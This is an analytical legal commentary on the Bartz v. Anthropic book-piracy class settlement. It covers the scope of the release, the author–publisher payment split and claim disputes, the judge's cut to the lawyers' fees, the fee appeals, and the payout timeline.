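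The destruction clause doesn't cover Books3, the first pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded. Yet the release covers past "retention, and use" of listed books and isn't limited to copies from LibGen and PiLiMi. An owner whose listed book was also in Books3 therefore seems to give up past claims over that copy without a promise that Anthropic will destroy it. The owner could still sue over what Anthropic has done with the copy since August 2025.

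Anthropic has to certify the destruction in writing to class counsel, but the clause doesn't provide for outside inspection. Authors who left the class are suing over the same downloads, so Anthropic may have a legal duty to keep some of the files as evidence until those cases end.

### What Anthropic said about its models

Martínez-Olguín also relied on Anthropic's statement in the agreement that no part of either pirated collection was in the training data of its commercially released large language models. If this is accurate, deleting those models would not remove anything they had learned directly from the pirated files. This is a good answer to Hale, although the judge did not spell it out.

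The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released commercially, so it is consistent with Alsup's finding that the company trained some models on parts of both collections. It also does not cover other copies of the same books, such as scans or files from Books3.

Class counsel described the promise more broadly than the agreement does. In *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), Lieff Cabraser told authors that Anthropic had certified that none of its commercial models used material from the two pirate collections. The agreement refers only to training data. Anthropic would not have broken the agreement's promise if it had used pirated books in experiments and then applied the results to a commercial model.

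The company's statement is a contractual promise, which the judge quoted without making her own finding. If it turned out to be false, class members would have some recourse, because the release does not cover claims about enforcing the settlement and the judge kept the power to hear them. The settlement does not specify what they would receive.

### What authors give up

In his preliminary opinion for the Northern District of California, Alsup divided the possible claims into AI inputs and AI outputs. Inputs are the books that Anthropic acquired, copied and used for training. Outputs are the texts its models write. Class members give up past claims about inputs but keep all claims about outputs, including past ones, so an author could still sue if Claude had reproduced long passages of a listed book for a user. They also keep claims over later conduct, which Alsup defined as starting on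 25 August 2025 and the agreement defines as conduct "after" that day.

The release covers more than the downloads for which Alsup had certified the class. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a law firm's guide for AI developers and their customers, lists past acquisition, retention and use of the books for training and internal research. The agreement also covers scanning and "uploading and seeding", or passing pieces of a file to other people while torrenting it. Class members also give up claims they don't know about, and the agreement waives the California protection that normally keeps people from doing this by accident.

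Past training is the most important of these additions. The Authors Guild explains in its guide to the settlement that Alsup's ruling that training was fair use applies only to the three authors who sued. Other class members could therefore have asked another judge to disagree. If a higher court later decides that AI companies need permission to train on books, the owners of listed books cannot collect for training before the cut-off, though they can still sue over later training.

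The agreement releases only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and the people who work for or represent them. Authors can still sue other AI companies that used the same pirate sites. The release covers training before the cut-off but not later copying or distribution, so authors may also have claims over older models that Anthropic kept distributing after that date, if a court decides that a model can itself be an unlawful copy of a book.

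### Why a narrow release helps the class

Story objected that the release was "overly narrow in scope" because it freed Anthropic only from liability for past conduct. Martínez-Olguín answered in a footnote that a narrow release benefits the class. Class members give up claims in exchange for the money, so if two settlements offer $3,000 a book, the one that releases fewer claims is better for them. Anthropic would have preferred a broader release. At a hearing in September 2025, Alsup had said that a company paying so much should get "a clean bill of health going forward", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement*. He meant that nobody else should be able to sue it over the same thing.

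Story's objection makes more sense alongside the request for a licensing scheme on the same page of the filing. Story apparently wanted a deal that would also govern Anthropic's future use of books. A similar plan had failed in the Google Books case, which authors and publishers brought because Google was scanning library books and showing short extracts online. The proposed settlement in that case would have let Google go much further and sell access to whole out-of-print books unless their owners objected.

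In 2011 Judge Denny Chin in New York rejected the Google Books settlement. It would have released claims over future conduct outside the lawsuit, and copyright owners who did nothing would have lost control over how Google sold their books. About 6,800 class members had opted out, compared with 350 valid and timely opt-outs in the Anthropic case. Alsup cited the Google settlement as one that failed "for releasing future claims" and noted that Anthropic was paying about ten times the Google settlement's maximum per book.

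The comparison supports Martínez-Olguín's answer. A scheme that licensed listed books to Anthropic would have bound thousands of authors who had never agreed to a licence, including some who oppose any use of their work by AI companies. Each owner can still negotiate a licence separately, but most individual authors have little bargaining power, whereas the class had a lot.

The release was also one of the few terms Martínez-Olguín could have changed herself. The agreement let the court narrow or broaden it and barred the parties from withdrawing because of such a change. Someone who thought authors were giving up too much could have asked her, for instance, to remove past training from the release. Her order mentions complaints about outputs and future conduct, which the release never covered, but it does not discuss such a request.

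### How authors and publishers share the payment

Publishers are in the class because a publisher with an exclusive licence legally owns the right to publish the book. The author keeps a financial interest in that right through royalties and counts as its "beneficial" owner. Both can sue when somebody copies the book. How they divide the proceeds depends mainly on their contract, and the *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025) provides a default split for owners who don't want to dispute the division.

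| Situation | Who receives the book's payment |
|---|---|
| Trade or university press book, and both sides accept the default | Half to the author, half to the publisher |
| Several co-authors | Equal parts of the authors' half |
| Educational book | No default; the owners state the shares they believe their contract provides |
| Contract with a different split | Any owner can reject the default and submit the contract |
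| One person or company owns all the rights | The whole payment to that owner |
| One owner files no claim | That owner gets the share stated on the other owner's form |
| That owner has not taken the money 18 months after final approval | The share goes to the owner who filed |

The plan counts authors as sole owners if they self-published or their publishers have returned their rights. A publisher can also be a sole owner, for example if it commissioned a book as work for hire.

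Alsup accepted the even split because most existing contracts would probably produce the same result. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that the lawyers made the split optional because they couldn't review every contract. Alsup had been suspicious of the many lawyers for authors' and publishers' groups working on the division. Writer Beware passed on a report that he suspected "some kind of global allocation". He approved the plan after the lawyers submitted a claim form that let any owner argue for a different share.

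If a book's owners disagree, its money stays in the fund, and the settlement administrator tries to help them agree before the dispute goes to the special master. Alsup had first planned to appoint the lawyer Naomi Jane Gray as special master. In November 2025 he turned down another candidate, Theodore Cheng, because he thought $1,000 an hour was too much, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup denies and criticizes Bartz book authors' Counsel* (2025). He appointed Cheng later that month.

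Scrivener's Error (2026), a blog that followed the case, gives an example of a dispute Cheng might hear, in which an author argues that the publisher is owed nothing because their contract expired in 1996. Martínez-Olguín's order confirms that Cheng's decisions are final and nobody can appeal them, though the blog had expected him to make recommendations to the judge. He can require the two sides to hand over a limited number of documents, which should help authors who have lost their contracts.

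This is quicker and cheaper than thousands of lawsuits over $1,500 each. But the submissions are confidential, so authors with identical contracts may never learn how he decided each other's cases. If he misreads a standard clause, no higher court can correct him.

### What Ruden and Bishop objected to

Martínez-Olguín named Ruden and Bishop as having challenged the plan. She summarised their objections as complaints that the dispute process did not include authors' agents and that Cheng would favour publishers. Ruden had objected two months before Alsup appointed Cheng, so the complaint about Cheng must have been Bishop's.

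She replied that the court had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. She cited no evidence of bias from either objector. Her reply is a reasonable answer to that charge, but she wrote nothing about agents.

She also took the summary of the objections almost word for word from class counsel's *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, although Bishop had told her in April that class counsel had misrepresented the objection. Bishop mainly objected that the plan presumed publishers were entitled to any share. To keep more than half, an author would have to fight a publisher that had its own lawyers, and class counsel wouldn't help the author. Bishop added that publishers had a reason to make claiming difficult, because they could collect money their authors failed to claim.

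Bishop went too far in arguing that authors were entitled to everything. A publisher with an exclusive licence owns part of what Anthropic infringed, and many trade contracts split money from infringement equally between author and publisher. But Bishop was right about the unclaimed money: if an author never takes their half, it eventually goes to the publisher, provided the publisher filed a claim. The same rule benefits an author whose publisher does nothing, but a large publisher is less likely to overlook a cheque than an elderly author or an author's heirs. The plan reduces this risk by requiring the administrator to send reminders and at least one more cheque.

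Bishop was not a class member, so Martínez-Olguín did not have to answer the objection. But she still had to decide whether the plan treated class members fairly, and Bishop had identified the part of it that most needed checking.

### What happened in September 2026

At the start of September, the administrator sent owners notices that let them see each other's claims. In an article updated through the autumn, Writer Beware listed 23 companies that authors had reported for claiming the full payment for books still in print. They included Scholastic, Chronicle Books and several university presses. Other publishers had claimed half or all of the payment for books whose rights they had already returned. One author found such claims on 16 books.

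Some publishers said this was a mistake. Steven Zacharius, the head of Kensington, blamed a misunderstanding of the form for claiming many books at once, and promised that authors would get their 50%. Authors said HarperCollins corrected claims on books it no longer had rights to. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) confirmed that certain publishers had told the administrator they meant to choose the default, and that the administrator was changing their claims.

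Most of these claims were probably mistakes, because many unrelated publishers made the same claim and several withdrew it when authors complained. The reports also came mostly from authors, who had no reason to report claims that shortchanged a publisher. The Authors Guild had heard from authors who claimed 100% because they thought they had their rights back, while the publisher claimed half. Nobody has published a count of wrong claims on either side.

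Writer Beware reported that some authors also found literary agencies listed in their notices for 15% to 25% of a payment, but several agencies said they had never made a claim. One agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract's payment clause. Hershberger (2026), in *Publisher Errors, Agent Claims, and More in the Anthropic Settlement*, also reported claims by apparent scammers.

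The notices protected authors who had filed a claim and checked the result. They could see the publisher's claim, upload a contract and, if necessary, take the dispute to Cheng. The administrator extended the time for settling disagreements from 30 to 60 days. Authors still complained that their corrections kept disappearing from the website, apparently because staff had to review each one by hand.

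Authors who had not filed claims had much less protection. The plan bases their share on the other owner's form, so a publisher's claim for 100% leaves them with nothing, and the plan bars them from challenging the split. Alsup (2025) had objected when class counsel put a similar rule into the notice, partly because it might push people to file claims when they would rather opt out. The rule stayed in the plan that Martínez-Olguín approved. If a publisher claims too much, these authors depend on the publisher or the administrator to notice, and Cheng, though neutral, can't help them unless someone brings him the dispute.

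### Textbooks and returned rights

Educational publishers mostly defended their large claims. Authors reported that Wiley and Pearson wanted between 75% and 90% of the payment. According to the Authors Guild, many textbook contracts transfer the whole copyright to the publisher and don't mention money from infringement, so publishers argue that the royalty rate should apply. An author with a 10% royalty would then receive about $300 of a $3,000 payment, instead of $1,500 under an even split. The publishers have a serious argument where they own the entire copyright. But a royalty is a share of sales, and the author can reply that the contract never applied it to compensation for piracy.

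The label "educational" is disputed. A *For Dummies* writer, commenting on Writer Beware's article, quoted Wiley as saying these books qualify because they are instructive and costly to edit and produce. The plan's definition also requires that educational books reach readers "for and through educational and professional markets", and the writer pointed out that ordinary bookshops sell the series. If Cheng agrees with the writer, the default of one half would apply.

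The problem with textbooks was visible before final approval. Publishers Weekly reported in *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors* that Sage, a textbook publisher, would email its authors again about the settlement. The administrator promised to tell those who had filed claims after Sage's first email that they could still revise them before the March deadline.

Cheng may also have to decide which date matters when a publisher has returned an author's rights. The plan treats such an author as the sole owner but doesn't say by when the publisher must have returned the rights. The Authors Guild says a publisher may still deserve half the payment if it returned them after 10 August 2022, the download date in the settlement agreement, because it owned them when Anthropic copied the book. That is a sensible reading of copyright law, but authors learned of it only after they had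 filed their claims.

Bishop had warned that authors would face these disputes without a lawyer. The Authors Guild has offered to represent its members before Cheng, but other authors have to find their own help. Martínez-Olguín ordered the parties to report any significant or recurring complaints after they distribute the money, and to explain how they resolved them.

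## Were the lawyers' fees too high?

Eight class members objected to the lawyers' fees, and Martínez-Olguín overruled them all. But in the same order she set the fee at $101,561,111, about a third of what class counsel had first requested.

In the settlement agreement, class counsel promised to ask for no more than 25% of the fund, and the notice gave class members that figure. In December 2025 they asked for 20%, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel file motion for attorneys fees* (2025) reported, and planned to share it with three other law firms. On 19 March 2026, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees* (2026) lowered the request to 12.5% and left out the other firms. Some later reports missed the change, including one from Courthouse News Service that still put the request at 20% after the May hearing.

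| Stage | Fee | Share of the $1.5 billion | Cost per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in the settlement agreement | $375 million | 25% | $851 |
| Request of December 2025 | $300 million | 20% | $681 |
| Request of March 2026 | $187.5 million | 12.5% | $426 |
| Award of July 2026 | $101.6 million | 6.8% | $231 |

The last column divides each fee by the 440,490 books that owners had claimed by mid-April. The judge's own reduction in the fees was worth about $195 a book, or $98 to an author who splits the payment evenly with a publisher.

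The novelist Courtney Milan, in a calculation reproduced by Writer Beware, subtracted the fee and all other costs from the fund and arrived at $3,127 a book. If Martínez-Olguín had granted everything class counsel asked for in March, the same calculation would give $2,931. Neither figure includes interest, and both are slightly high because owners kept filing claims. Using the 448,000 books claimed by the May hearing lowers Milan's figure to about $3,075.

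### Two ways to set a fee

Class members don't hire their lawyers or negotiate the fee. The lawyers take their fee from the money they win, and under Rule 23(h) the judge decides how much is reasonable. Few class members have enough at stake to contest the fee, and the defendant usually doesn't care how the other side divides the money, so the judge may be the only person who examines it closely.

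Judges in the Ninth Circuit can set lawyers' fees in two ways. They can award a percentage of the settlement fund, normally starting from 25%. Or they can use the lodestar, which is the number of hours the lawyers reasonably worked multiplied by reasonable hourly rates. They can then raise or lower the lodestar with a multiplier that reflects the quality of the work, the result, the difficulty of the case and the lawyers' risk of earning nothing.

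A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to hold out for a larger settlement, but it can pay them an enormous sum for modest work. The lodestar ties the fee to the hours worked, so it pays slow lawyers more than fast ones. The appeals court therefore encourages judges to calculate the fee by one method and check it with the other.

The 25% starting point can overpay lawyers in very large settlements. If a defendant copied twice as many books, the settlement may be twice as big, even if the lawyers questioned the same witnesses and wrote the same briefs. In *Bluetooth*, the Ninth Circuit told judges to lower the percentage or switch to the lodestar when 25% of a "megafund" would be a windfall for the hours worked. It had already said in *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002) that the benchmark may be of little help in such cases. But it refused there, and again in *Optical Disk Drive* (2020), to require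 that the percentage fall as the fund grows. Class counsel stressed that no rule required a lower percentage, while Martínez-Olguín relied on the warnings about windfalls.

### How the judge reached $101.6 million

Class counsel requested $187.5 million. They estimated their lodestar, the value of their hours at their normal rates, at $27,082,963, so the request was 6.92 times that amount. In the Northern District of California's final order, the judge called this "far outside the range" that courts in the circuit had found reasonable for very large funds. She concluded that awarding a percentage of the fund would produce a windfall, so she multiplied the lodestar by 3.75 instead.

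The lodestar covers 34,381.6 hours at rates from $550 to $2,250 an hour, averaging about $788. With the multiplier, class counsel receive about $2,954 an hour, more than the highest rate any of them charged.

More than a third of the hours were projected. The two firms had worked 22,490.6 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027, on tasks such as answering class members' questions and resolving claims. Martínez-Olguín applied the same multiplier to these hours as to the rest and didn't explain why. A multiplier partly rewards lawyers for the risk of earning nothing, and that risk was much smaller once Anthropic had signed and Alsup had given preliminary approval. At the average rate, the projected hours account for about $35 million of the award. They may have been cheaper than average, since class counsel's work between December and mid-March cost about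 $667 an hour. Even at that rate, with the multiplier, they account for about $30 million.

Counting future work also made the March request look more moderate. Without the projected hours, it would have been roughly ten times class counsel's lodestar.

The judge can withhold up to 10% of the fee, about $10.2 million, if class counsel's actual lodestar falls short of their estimate. Counsel had offered to leave that 10% in the fund until they report on how the settlement money was distributed, and she ordered them to say in that report whether there was a shortfall. A shortfall looks unlikely, because they had already worked 43% of the projected hours by mid-March, less than a quarter of the way through the period. The condition also gives them a poor incentive, since they could lose money by finishing the job in fewer hours.

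The judge's reasons explain a multiplier near the top of the usual range, but not why she chose 3.75 rather than 3. She found that the quality of the lawyers' work, the result, the novelty of the case and the risk all favoured them, and noted that multipliers in the circuit generally run from 1 to 4. Each whole point added $27 million to the fees, or $61 per claimed book. The range comes from a survey in *Vizcaino* of funds between $50 million and $200 million, in which 20 of 24 multipliers fell between 1 and 4.

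She also compared the result with the percentages in *Vizcaino*, which ranged from 2.8% to 40% of the fund. The 6.8% award falls within that range, but so do 12.5% and 25%, so this comparison could not have ruled out the windfall she was trying to avoid.

### How the fee compares

Martínez-Olguín cited four other large class actions that are useful for comparison.

| Case | Fund | Lawyers' share | Multiplier |
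|---|---|---|---|
| *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015) | $203 million | — | 5.5 |
| *High-Tech Employee Antitrust* (2015) | $415 million | 9.8% | 2.5 |
| *Facebook Consumer Privacy* (2023) | $725 million | 25% | 1.99 |
| *College Athlete NIL* (2025) | $1.976 billion | 20% | 3.3 or 3.4 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) | $1.5 billion | 6.8% | 3.75 |

(She gave the Facebook fund as $750 million, but class counsel's figure of $725 million is the right one.)

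The fee in *Bartz* is the lowest of those shown as a percentage of the fund, but the second highest as a multiple of the lodestar. The Facebook lawyers earned about $181 million from a fund half the size because their lodestar was more than three times as large.

Class counsel thought *College Athlete NIL*, a case about payments to college athletes, was perhaps the closest comparison. The judge there awarded $395.2 million in fees and declined to calculate a lodestar, but at the May hearing class counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier had been 3.3 or 3.4. This hurt their argument, because they were asking for a multiplier about twice as high. A multiplier of 3.3 or 3.4 also means that the athletes' lawyers had a lodestar of at least $116 million, more than four times the one in *Bartz*.

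*Gutierrez* was a better precedent for them. Alsup had decided that case and given Lieff Cabraser a multiplier of 5.5, which in *Bartz* would have produced a fee of about $149 million. Martínez-Olguín pointed out that the lawyers in *Gutierrez* had taken the case through a trial and defended two appeals, which is a good reason to pay them more generously than lawyers who settled three months before trial. In *High-Tech*, by contrast, the judge had refused a multiplier of 4.8 as "simply too high for a settlement of this size".

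Class counsel also cited multipliers of 8.3, 8.5 and 15.6. All three came from cases decided in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania between 2001 and 2009, with funds of $350 million or less. Martínez-Olguín did not discuss them.

Figures from class counsel's own expert show how unusual such multipliers are. *Declaration of Professor William B. Rubenstein* (2025) puts the average at about 2 in all class actions and 3.2 in those with large funds. Rubenstein, a Harvard law professor whom class counsel paid a flat fee in advance, argued that these averages are probably too low, because multipliers are known for only about half of class actions and lawyers are more likely to volunteer theirs when it is small. His caution about the data is fair, but the judge still awarded class counsel a multiplier above the average for large funds.

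### Should fast work pay more?

Class counsel had a serious argument that using the lodestar would penalize them for doing well. Rubenstein compared their work with nine other settlements of between $1 billion and $6.5 billion. The lawyers in those cases worked between 37,466 and 677,000 hours, while class counsel worked 26,191, a count that apparently includes some other lawyers' time. Class counsel recovered about $57,300 per hour, 3.6 times the median of the nine cases.

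Class counsel also argued that they had made the case as large as it was. The original complaint was about Books3, for which Alsup later refused to certify a class. Class counsel said that Anthropic at first tried to limit discovery to its commercially released models, which would have hidden its use of LibGen and PiLiMi. They said they learned of the two collections only by asking the court to order more disclosure. Varona (2026) reported in *Authors' Attys Call Anthropic's $1.5B IP Deal Their 'Creation'* that the lawyers called the settlement "the creation of class counsel" at the May hearing.

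Anthropic disagreed, arguing that the number of works on the list had determined the size of the settlement. Both sides had a point. Without the discovery work, there might have been no class. But once the lawyers had found the two collections and worked out how to match files to registrations, each extra book on the list added about $3,000 and needed little extra legal argument.

Martínez-Olguín answered in a footnote that efficient work and thorough discovery are "expected of any adequate class counsel" and don't make a percentage of such a large fund any less of a windfall. She added that a multiplier can reward lawyers for settling quickly, since their speed reduces the lodestar.

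The multiplier does this only in part. If class counsel had spent three times as many hours reaching the same settlement and the judge had used the Facebook multiplier of 1.99, their fee would have been about $162 million, some $60 million more than they got. A judge might not accept so many hours as reasonable, but the example shows why Rubenstein warned that relying too heavily on the lodestar can encourage lawyers to prolong a case.

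The judge also gave the discovery work too little credit. Competent lawyers should ask what a defendant copied, but the answer rarely turns a case about one collection into a $1.5 billion settlement. This was a reason for a high multiplier, but whether it justified one above 3.75 is a matter of judgement, and her award still paid the lawyers well, at nearly $3,000 an hour.

### Lawyers the court had not appointed

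A quarter of the December request, $75 million, was for firms the court had never appointed to represent the class. Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, a copyright firm, had worked with the authors. Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak had joined after class certification to work with publishers. Class counsel therefore gave up less than it seems when they lowered the request from 20% to 12.5% of the settlement. Of the $112.5 million reduction, $75 million was for these other firms. Class counsel's own share fell from $225 million to $187.5 million, or by a sixth.

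In September 2025, before anyone had objected to the fees, Alsup expressed unease about "hangers on with all this money", according to Bloomberg Law. He also told class counsel that "not one penny" would go to any other lawyer. When they asked to return to the question later, he softened this to "probably never".

He was angry when he saw the request. On 23 December, in his memorandum for the Northern District of California, he called the firms "interlopers" and advised his successor to pay them nothing, not even out of class counsel's own fee. His main reasons were these:

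- Class counsel could and should have done most of the work themselves.
- He had never examined the firms for conflicts of interest or had a chance to prevent duplicated work.
- Publishers would normally pay their own lawyers, so paying those lawyers from the fund would give some publishers a better deal than the rest of the class.
- The notice had not told class members that other firms would seek money too.

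Anthropic could cancel the settlement if too many owners opted out, so class counsel needed authors and publishers to stay in. Alsup also saw "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the other three firms far more than their normal rates in exchange for using their influence with authors and publishers. He had noticed that the 9.32 multiplier the request gave for class counsel combined all the firms. When he separated them, class counsel's multiplier was about 8, and the other three firms' were about 11, 14 and 96.

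These multipliers justified his questions but did not prove a bargain. He ordered every firm to disclose its fee agreements by 30 December. According to class counsel, all the firms declared that they had no agreement to share fees with any party or class member, and that their only fee-sharing agreements were for work in this case. Alsup had suggested that his successor might appoint someone to investigate further, but Martínez-Olguín's final order mentions no investigation.

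Bishop accused class counsel of hiding Alsup's concerns from the new judge. According to Authors Alliance, Bishop called their silence in two filings "an affirmative misrepresentation of the record". But class counsel discussed the memorandum at length in their March filing on fees, and said they had posted it on the settlement website. Martínez-Olguín also cited the memorandum, so she knew about it.

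Class counsel also defended the three firms, while accepting that the court would not pay them. They pointed out that the Ninth Circuit allows payment to lawyers outside the appointed team if their work benefited the class. They said Cowan DeBaets had advised on fair use and copyright ownership before certification, and the publishers' firms had helped compile the Works List, prepare witnesses and secure the settlement. They also corrected Alsup, who had written that Cowan DeBaets first appeared in the case the day before the September 2025 hearing. The court had in fact admitted one of the firm's partners to the case a year earlier.

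Martínez-Olguín settled the question in a two-sentence footnote. She awarded the firms nothing "for the reasons previously explained", referring to Alsup's memorandum. Several of his reasons are strong, especially that class members did not learn about the extra lawyers from the notice. But he wrote the memorandum as advice to the judge who would decide, and he admitted he could not assess what the firms had added. She did not assess it either, and she did not say whether class counsel may share their own fee with the firms. Alsup had firmly opposed such sharing. The excluded firms have appealed.

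### Expenses and service awards

Class counsel asked for $2,975,197 to reimburse their expenses, including experts and mediation. Martínez-Olguín approved all of it except $340,000 that the non-appointed lawyers had contributed. She also approved a reserve of $18.22 million for future costs, about $15 million of it for JND.

The reserve comes to about $41 per claimed book. An objector named Golomski challenged it, and another named Smith wanted class counsel to forfeit their expenses if the Works List contained any errors. The judge replied that neither had explained why the costs were unreasonable. She compared the reserve, which is 1.2% of the fund, with a data breach settlement in which administration took 20%. A small percentage of $1.5 billion can still include waste, so her rule that nobody may spend money from the reserve without her permission is a better safeguard. Class counsel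 must show what each cost was for and why it was reasonable.

The three class representatives were to receive $50,000 each. Judges allow such awards because representatives do work that benefits the rest of the class, but keep them modest because a large award could tempt a representative to support a bad deal. Martínez-Olguín called $50,000 "unreasonable" and awarded $15,000. Representatives in *High-Tech* had received $80,000 and $120,000, but they had risked retaliation at work, and she saw no evidence of a similar risk here.

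The judge was strict with Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, even though she acknowledged that they had answered extensive discovery requests, testified in depositions, travelled to several hearings and treated their duties to the class "as their jobs". Class counsel had also cited awards of $125,000 in *College Athlete NIL*, but she did not discuss that case in relation to their awards. The reduction saved the class $105,000 in total, or about 24 cents per claimed book.

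### Did the objectors bring the fee down?

Martínez-Olguín overruled the fee objections "in light of the reduced award", which suggests that the cut resolved most of them. She also wrote that the objectors did not appreciate the economics of class actions or the risk the lawyers had taken, and that their main complaint was that class counsel could have won more money.

That describes Sappington's objection well. He wanted to cut the fee by 98.8%, because the settlement was that far below what he took to be the maximum penalty. Even if the cut were applied to a fee at the 25% cap, the lawyers would have received $4.5 million, a sixth of their lodestar. No firm could afford to bring such cases if it earned less than its ordinary rates when it won and nothing when it lost.

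But her description doesn't fit everyone. Bond supported the settlement but worried about when the lawyers would be paid. Miles also supported it but objected to the fees. Story complained that the fee was "disconnected from actual workload requirements" and implied that the hourly rates were excessive. Class counsel answered that the Ninth Circuit prefers percentage fees because they give lawyers the same interest as the class. Martínez-Olguín then rejected a percentage for essentially the reason Story had given, that it would have paid too much for the hours worked.

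Class counsel had also been unfair to Sappington and another objector, Sills. They told the judge that the two had wrongly assumed a request for 25% "when it is half that", but class counsel had lowered the request to that level only that same day. When the two objected, the request was still 20%, and the figure in the notice was 25%.

The order of events gives most of the credit for the reduction to other people.

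| Reduction | Amount | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms' share dropped | $75 million | Alsup and Anthropic |
| Class counsel's own share lowered | $37.5 million | Mainly Alsup, with Anthropic and a few objectors |
| Final cut | $85.9 million | Martínez-Olguín, using a method Anthropic had suggested |

Alsup wrote in December that even $225 million "would bust all belief", because the size of the fund depended so much on the size of the class. Class counsel said they lowered their request to allay the court's concerns, though elsewhere in the same filing they also mentioned seven objectors. Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* credits the reduction to the court and "a very small number of commenters", while PYMNTS, citing Reuters, credits it to Anthropic and two judges.

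Anthropic itself objected to the $75 million requested for the other firms, saying there was "scant justification" for it, according to Lidgett's *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says* (2025). *Anthropic objects to attorneys' fees for Non-Class Counsel* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the company took no position on the exact fee but suggested that the lodestar might be a better basis for class counsel's fee than a percentage. Anthropic also cited *High-Tech* and *Gutierrez*, two of the cases Martínez-Olguín later used.

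She cut the $50,000 figure for service awards by 70%, even though nobody had objected to it and one class member, Larson, had partly supported it. This is further evidence that she would probably have reduced the lawyers' fee without any objections. At most, the objectors added a little weight to concerns that Alsup and Anthropic had already raised.

Anthropic would not have saved any money by getting the fees reduced. Class counsel suspected that it wanted to discourage good firms from suing it again, since the narrow release leaves it open to new class actions. That motive is plausible and gives authors some reason to be wary of Anthropic's advice on fees. A lower fee adds about $195 per book to the payments from this settlement, but it may also make the next case against an AI company less attractive to the lawyers who would have to fund it.

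## Did the decision survive, and who has been paid?

No class member appealed the approval in time, so the settlement became final in August 2026. Authors and publishers began receiving money in the last week of November. Two groups of lawyers appealed, but only because the judge had awarded them no fees.

### Why the fee appeals did not stop the payments

In a federal civil case, the losing side normally has 30 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal. Martínez-Olguín entered judgment on 20 July, so the deadline was 19 August. Class members who had objected could also have appealed, because the Supreme Court held in *Devlin v. Scardelletti* (2002) that they don't first have to become formal parties to the case.

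A single objector's appeal could have held up everyone's money. The settlement administrator can't pay anyone before the Effective Date, which falls one business day after the appeal deadline or, if someone appeals the approval, after the appeal ends with the approval intact. Appeals to the Ninth Circuit often take more than a year. In other class actions, objectors have used such delays to demand money for dropping weak appeals. Since 2018, Rule 23(e)(5)(B) has forbidden those payments unless a judge approves them.

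The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* makes an exception for appeals "solely with respect to the Fee Award and/or service awards". An appeal about fees can change how much of the fund goes to lawyers but can't undo the settlement, so there is little reason to make half a million owners wait for the result.

The two appeals came from the firms the court had never appointed. The publishers' firms, Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak, filed one together, and Cowan DeBaets filed the other. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out a possible problem with the notice from the publishers' firms. They wrote that they intended to focus on fees, but, read literally, their notice covers the whole judgment, "including all prior orders encompassed in that decision".

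Lawyers often word a notice broadly to keep the right to raise an argument later, and few people took the wording as a threat to the settlement. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) described both appeals as challenging only the fees. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* concluded that payments could go ahead. Most importantly, Anthropic agreed. In Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September, the authors' lawyers told the judge that both sides considered the Effective Date to have passed. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since it would have struggled to recover money from hundreds of thousands of people if an appeals court had later overturned the approval.

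Both appeals were pending when class counsel filed that report, and the Ninth Circuit would have to move unusually fast to decide them before 2027. The appeals could still cost the class a little. In something close to the worst case, the excluded firms would win the full $75 million they originally wanted and the money would come out of the fund, reducing the payment for each claimed book by about $167. If the Ninth Circuit found Martínez-Olguín's two-sentence explanation too thin, it would more likely send the question back to her, and she could decide to take any payment out of class counsel's fee instead. Class counsel told her that Anthropic's last $450 million would more than cover any reserve for the appeals, so there was no need to hold back part of the first payment.

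### Stacy Werner's late request

Stacy Werner, who had objected to the notice and the Works List, posted an "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal" on 25 August, six days after the deadline. Class counsel argued that this was not a notice of appeal, that it was now too late to file one, and that the judge could refuse the request without asking for further argument.

Their point about the title is the weaker one. In *Smith v. Barry* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an informal document can count as a notice of appeal if it contains the necessary information. Lateness is much harder to excuse. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), it threw out a man's appeal even though he had met the deadline a judge gave him, because the judge had miscounted the days.

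But class counsel did not mention that the appeal rules let a late appellant ask for more time. Werner had until 18 September to ask Martínez-Olguín for an extension by showing good cause or excusable neglect, the standard that had helped Laura Esquivel leave the class late. Werner's request did not stop the payments in November.

### From the fund to the owners

By 19 August, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion into the settlement fund, 70% of what it owed. Interest had raised the fund's balance to about $1.075 billion when class counsel reported in September.

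The agreement gave the administrator 28 days from the Effective Date to send payments, which would have meant mid-September, but it let class counsel choose a later date. Counsel first promised payment by 15 November. According to PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, the administrator then gave co-owners more time to settle disagreements about their shares, and on 23 October the two sides told the court they expected to pay in the week of 23 November.

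The delay cost class members little. Class counsel expected the fund to earn about $8 million in interest, or $18 a book, between the September report and mid-November. The extra weeks also gave authors time to find publishers' mistaken claims before the money left the fund. On 13 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the administrator sent notices to owners whose books were due for payment. Owners had until 20 November to dispute the listed shares, and a dispute moved the book to a later payment round.

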